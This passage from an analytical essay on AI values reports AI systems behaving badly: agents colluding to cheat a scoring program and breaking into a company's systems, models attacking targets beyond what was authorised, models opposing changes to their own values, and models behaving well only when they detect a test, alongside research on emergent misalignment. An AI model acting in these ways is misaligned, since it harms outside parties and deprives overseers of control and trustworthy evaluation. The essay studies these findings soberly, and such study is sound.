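The deception in the first set of examples seems to have mattered, because insecure code alone did not cause the change. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the model learned to write it but still behaved well elsewhere.

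Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), other researchers have since produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The altered models can still refuse openly harmful requests, so they have not simply lost their safeguards.

These results support the orthogonality thesis in a limited way. Six thousand examples are very few compared with GPT-4o's original training, and the new model could still use the knowledge from that training to answer questions and write programs. Most of what made it capable was therefore compatible with a much nastier character. But the model was not as single-minded as a paperclip maker, since it gave acceptable answers most of the time. A malicious answer is also weaker evidence of an aim than a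 plan the model carries out.

The results also suggest that good and bad traits come in bundles. If traits were fully independent, training on insecure code would produce only insecure code. One explanation, described in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), is that models learn human characters from human writing. In that writing, someone who secretly sabotages a customer's software is probably unpleasant in other ways. Training that makes sabotage more likely may therefore make that whole character more likely.

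If this explanation is right, designers might not have to teach a model every value separately, because training it to be honest and considerate in many situations could also give it the rest of a decent character. Torres's comparison with a phone number, where one wrong digit ruins everything, would then be too pessimistic. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a model that had gone wrong in this way.

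Like Heylighen's account of language models, this supports Kurzweil's view more than the rationalists' view, because a model could learn from novels which traits go together without identifying any reason why they do.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from the web, using the highest-voted answers in one test and the lowest-voted in another. Both sets made the models behave worse on unrelated questions, although the lowest-voted answers did more damage. The idea of bundled characters does not easily explain why the highest-voted answers did any damage, since people don't associate good chemistry answers with villains. Perhaps further training of almost any kind can undo some of what a model learned in its safety training.

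### What larger models prefer

Games measure only a few kinds of choice. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure models' values more broadly. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which event in a pair they would prefer. They then gave each event a score, called its utility, so that a higher score meant the model was more likely to choose it.

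The scores fitted larger models' preferences better. A small model might prefer a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a kettle and a kettle to a parrot, and no set of scores can represent such a cycle. In the largest models, these cycles made up less than 1 percent of cases. When researchers asked these models open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 percent of the time.

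A model's preferences can be orderly without being good. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were generally more opposed to gaining power by coercion, which is reassuring. But they were also more opposed to changes to their own values, which would be dangerous in a powerful system with bad values.

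Larger models from different companies also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues think the likely cause is that companies train their models on much the same text. A rationalist might hope instead that the models are starting to converge on moral truth, but it is hard to believe that better reasoning would lead a model to value one Japanese life as much as ten American ones.

The exchange rates may be misleading. To estimate them, the researchers assumed that the utility of *N* lives in a given country is *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *a* measures how much the number of lives matters and *b* how much the model favours that country. If *a* is the same for two countries, the model will trade ten lives in one for a single life in the other when their values of *b* differ by *a* ln 10. This is also the difference in utility between 10 lives and 100 in the same country. If a model hardly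 distinguishes 10 lives from 100, then *a* is small, and even a slight preference for one country produces an enormous exchange rate. The ten-to-one figure could therefore reflect insensitivity to numbers as much as a strong bias against Americans.

The model could answer only "A" or "B", so it couldn't answer that all lives matter equally. The researchers switched the order of the options to detect indifference, but someone who cares equally about two strangers might still lean one way if forced to choose. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

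Later studies have confirmed that the preferences are orderly but questioned how much they influence behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that, for seven newer models, scores fitted to some choices predicted 94 percent of the others, but that there was a gap between those scores and how the models behaved. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that the preferences a model reveals by choosing under uncertainty predict its actions much better than the ones it states. People also don't always act on the values they state.

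In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied a related task, in which models estimate how much a person would pay for things. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, she should be willing to pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. The models' estimates were not consistent in this way. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, but the inconsistency is a reason to be careful with any method that relies on the exact numbers a model gives.

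A model with more consistent preferences may not make more consistent mistakes. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high has a consistent error, while one that gives a different reading each time has a random error. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports that on an artificial task, increasing model size reduced consistent error much more than random error. If this is true of AI in general, more capable systems may fail more by acting erratically than by steadily pursuing a harmful goal, though erratic failures could still do a lot of damage.

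### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated for six days at OpenAI and published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's summary of the findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack.

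METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept it. This resembles the harm without malice that Bostrom warns about. But by noze's account, 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were fakes, so the agents' written reasoning is an imperfect guide to their motives. At least one agent declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

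The incident shows that highly capable AI systems can cooperate very well in doing something they shouldn't, but not that their capability gave them that aim. The Decoder reported that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs rewarded this sort of behaviour. If developers reward agents for high scores, some agents will learn to get them by cheating.

Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the UK AI Security Institute tested on its cybersecurity evaluations tried to reach its goal by forbidden means at least some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model at the time, tried this in 12.6 percent of tests. Forkast reports that it also cheated more than any other public model on one standard setup in METR's tests.

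OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, seems better or worse behaved than Sol depending on the test. OpenAI says that Astra is less likely overall to break security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one of OpenAI's comparisons, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. But in September the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with some safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated outside targets in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol.

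Part of that difference could come from skill, because a model has to both attempt an attack and succeed to complete it. If both models had attempted the attack in 30 percent of runs, Astra would have needed to succeed in 97 percent of its attempts and Sol in only 21 percent to produce these figures. Astra would then be much more dangerous without having worse aims. Researchers who want to compare motives should count attempts as well as completed attacks, though a capable model may also make fewer attempts because it can foresee failure.

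The institute's explanation, according to SecurityBrief UK, is that the agent persistently pursued its objective. Developers deliberately train agents to be persistent because customers want agents that don't give up at the first obstacle. Persistence becomes a fault when the agent disregards the people in its way or the limits they have set.

A model that recognises a test can behave well during it and differently afterwards. OpenAI's (2026) system card for Astra, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports on how often the model's written reasoning mentions grading or monitoring. More capable models are probably better at recognising tests, so they could appear to improve even if their aims stayed the same.

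In late September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. A single model can't establish a trend, but OpenAI evidently could not rely on the upgrade to produce good behaviour. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI researchers had reduced ten alignment failures, ways models act against their developers' intentions. This is encouraging evidence that deliberate work can improve models' behaviour, but it doesn't show how a model would behave if only its reasoning improved.

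### How to test reasoning by itself

An ideal experiment would raise a model's reasoning ability and leave its moral training unchanged. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) comes closest. Researchers gave models further training on mathematics, logic and everyday reasoning, then tested whether they would comply with harmful requests. The models generally became more willing to comply, although one small model, OLMo2-1B, improved on one of the three tests. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) proposes to counter this by penalising changes, during reasoning training, to the internal patterns that distinguish safe from unsafe behaviour.

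These results are evidence against the idea that training in logic makes a model more careful about harm. But the extra training may have weakened the models' earlier safety training, as the chemistry answers apparently did. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to give other copies of each model the same amount of further training on material that requires no reasoning, such as railway timetables. If both groups got worse by the same amount, reasoning would not be the cause. Refusing harmful requests is also only a small part of benevolence.

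A better test would start with copies of one model and train some to care about others, some to care only about an unrelated goal, and some to enjoy causing harm. The researchers would then train all of them on the same problems in mathematics and logic, with a timetable group for each. At every stage they would give the copies chances to gain by hurting someone who could not hit back, with no sign that it was a test, and count how often they tried. The possible results would mean different things:

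| Result as reasoning improves, compared with the timetable groups | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| All the copies become kinder | Reasoning pushes different aims towards benevolence |
| Each copy keeps its aim and pursues it better | Reasoning serves whatever aim is already there |
| The kind copies become less kind | Reasoning weakens kindness that comes from training |

The first result would be the best evidence yet that intelligent minds with bad aims are unlikely, though even that would not refute the orthogonality thesis.

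The model's training data is the hardest thing to control. It would include thousands of moral arguments written by people, so an indifferent copy of the model that became kinder might be drawing on human opinions instead of discovering anything. Researchers could remove moral writing from the data, but almost every novel, law and newspaper contains some. If they removed too much, the model might lack information about what hurts people, and any harm it did could result from that gap rather than from its reasoning.

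A simpler test is to change only how long a model thinks. GPT-4o became much less cooperative when it wrote out more steps, o3-mini became somewhat more cooperative with greater effort, and Affonso found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved almost the same with or without extended thinking. These results show no general move towards kindness. A rationalist can fairly object that the models were thinking about how to play a game, and that nobody had asked them whether their aims were worth having. Researchers could ask an indifferent copy that question and give it as long as it needed. It would probably write a good essay because its training data contains so many, so they would also have to watch what it did the next time it could profit by hurting someone.
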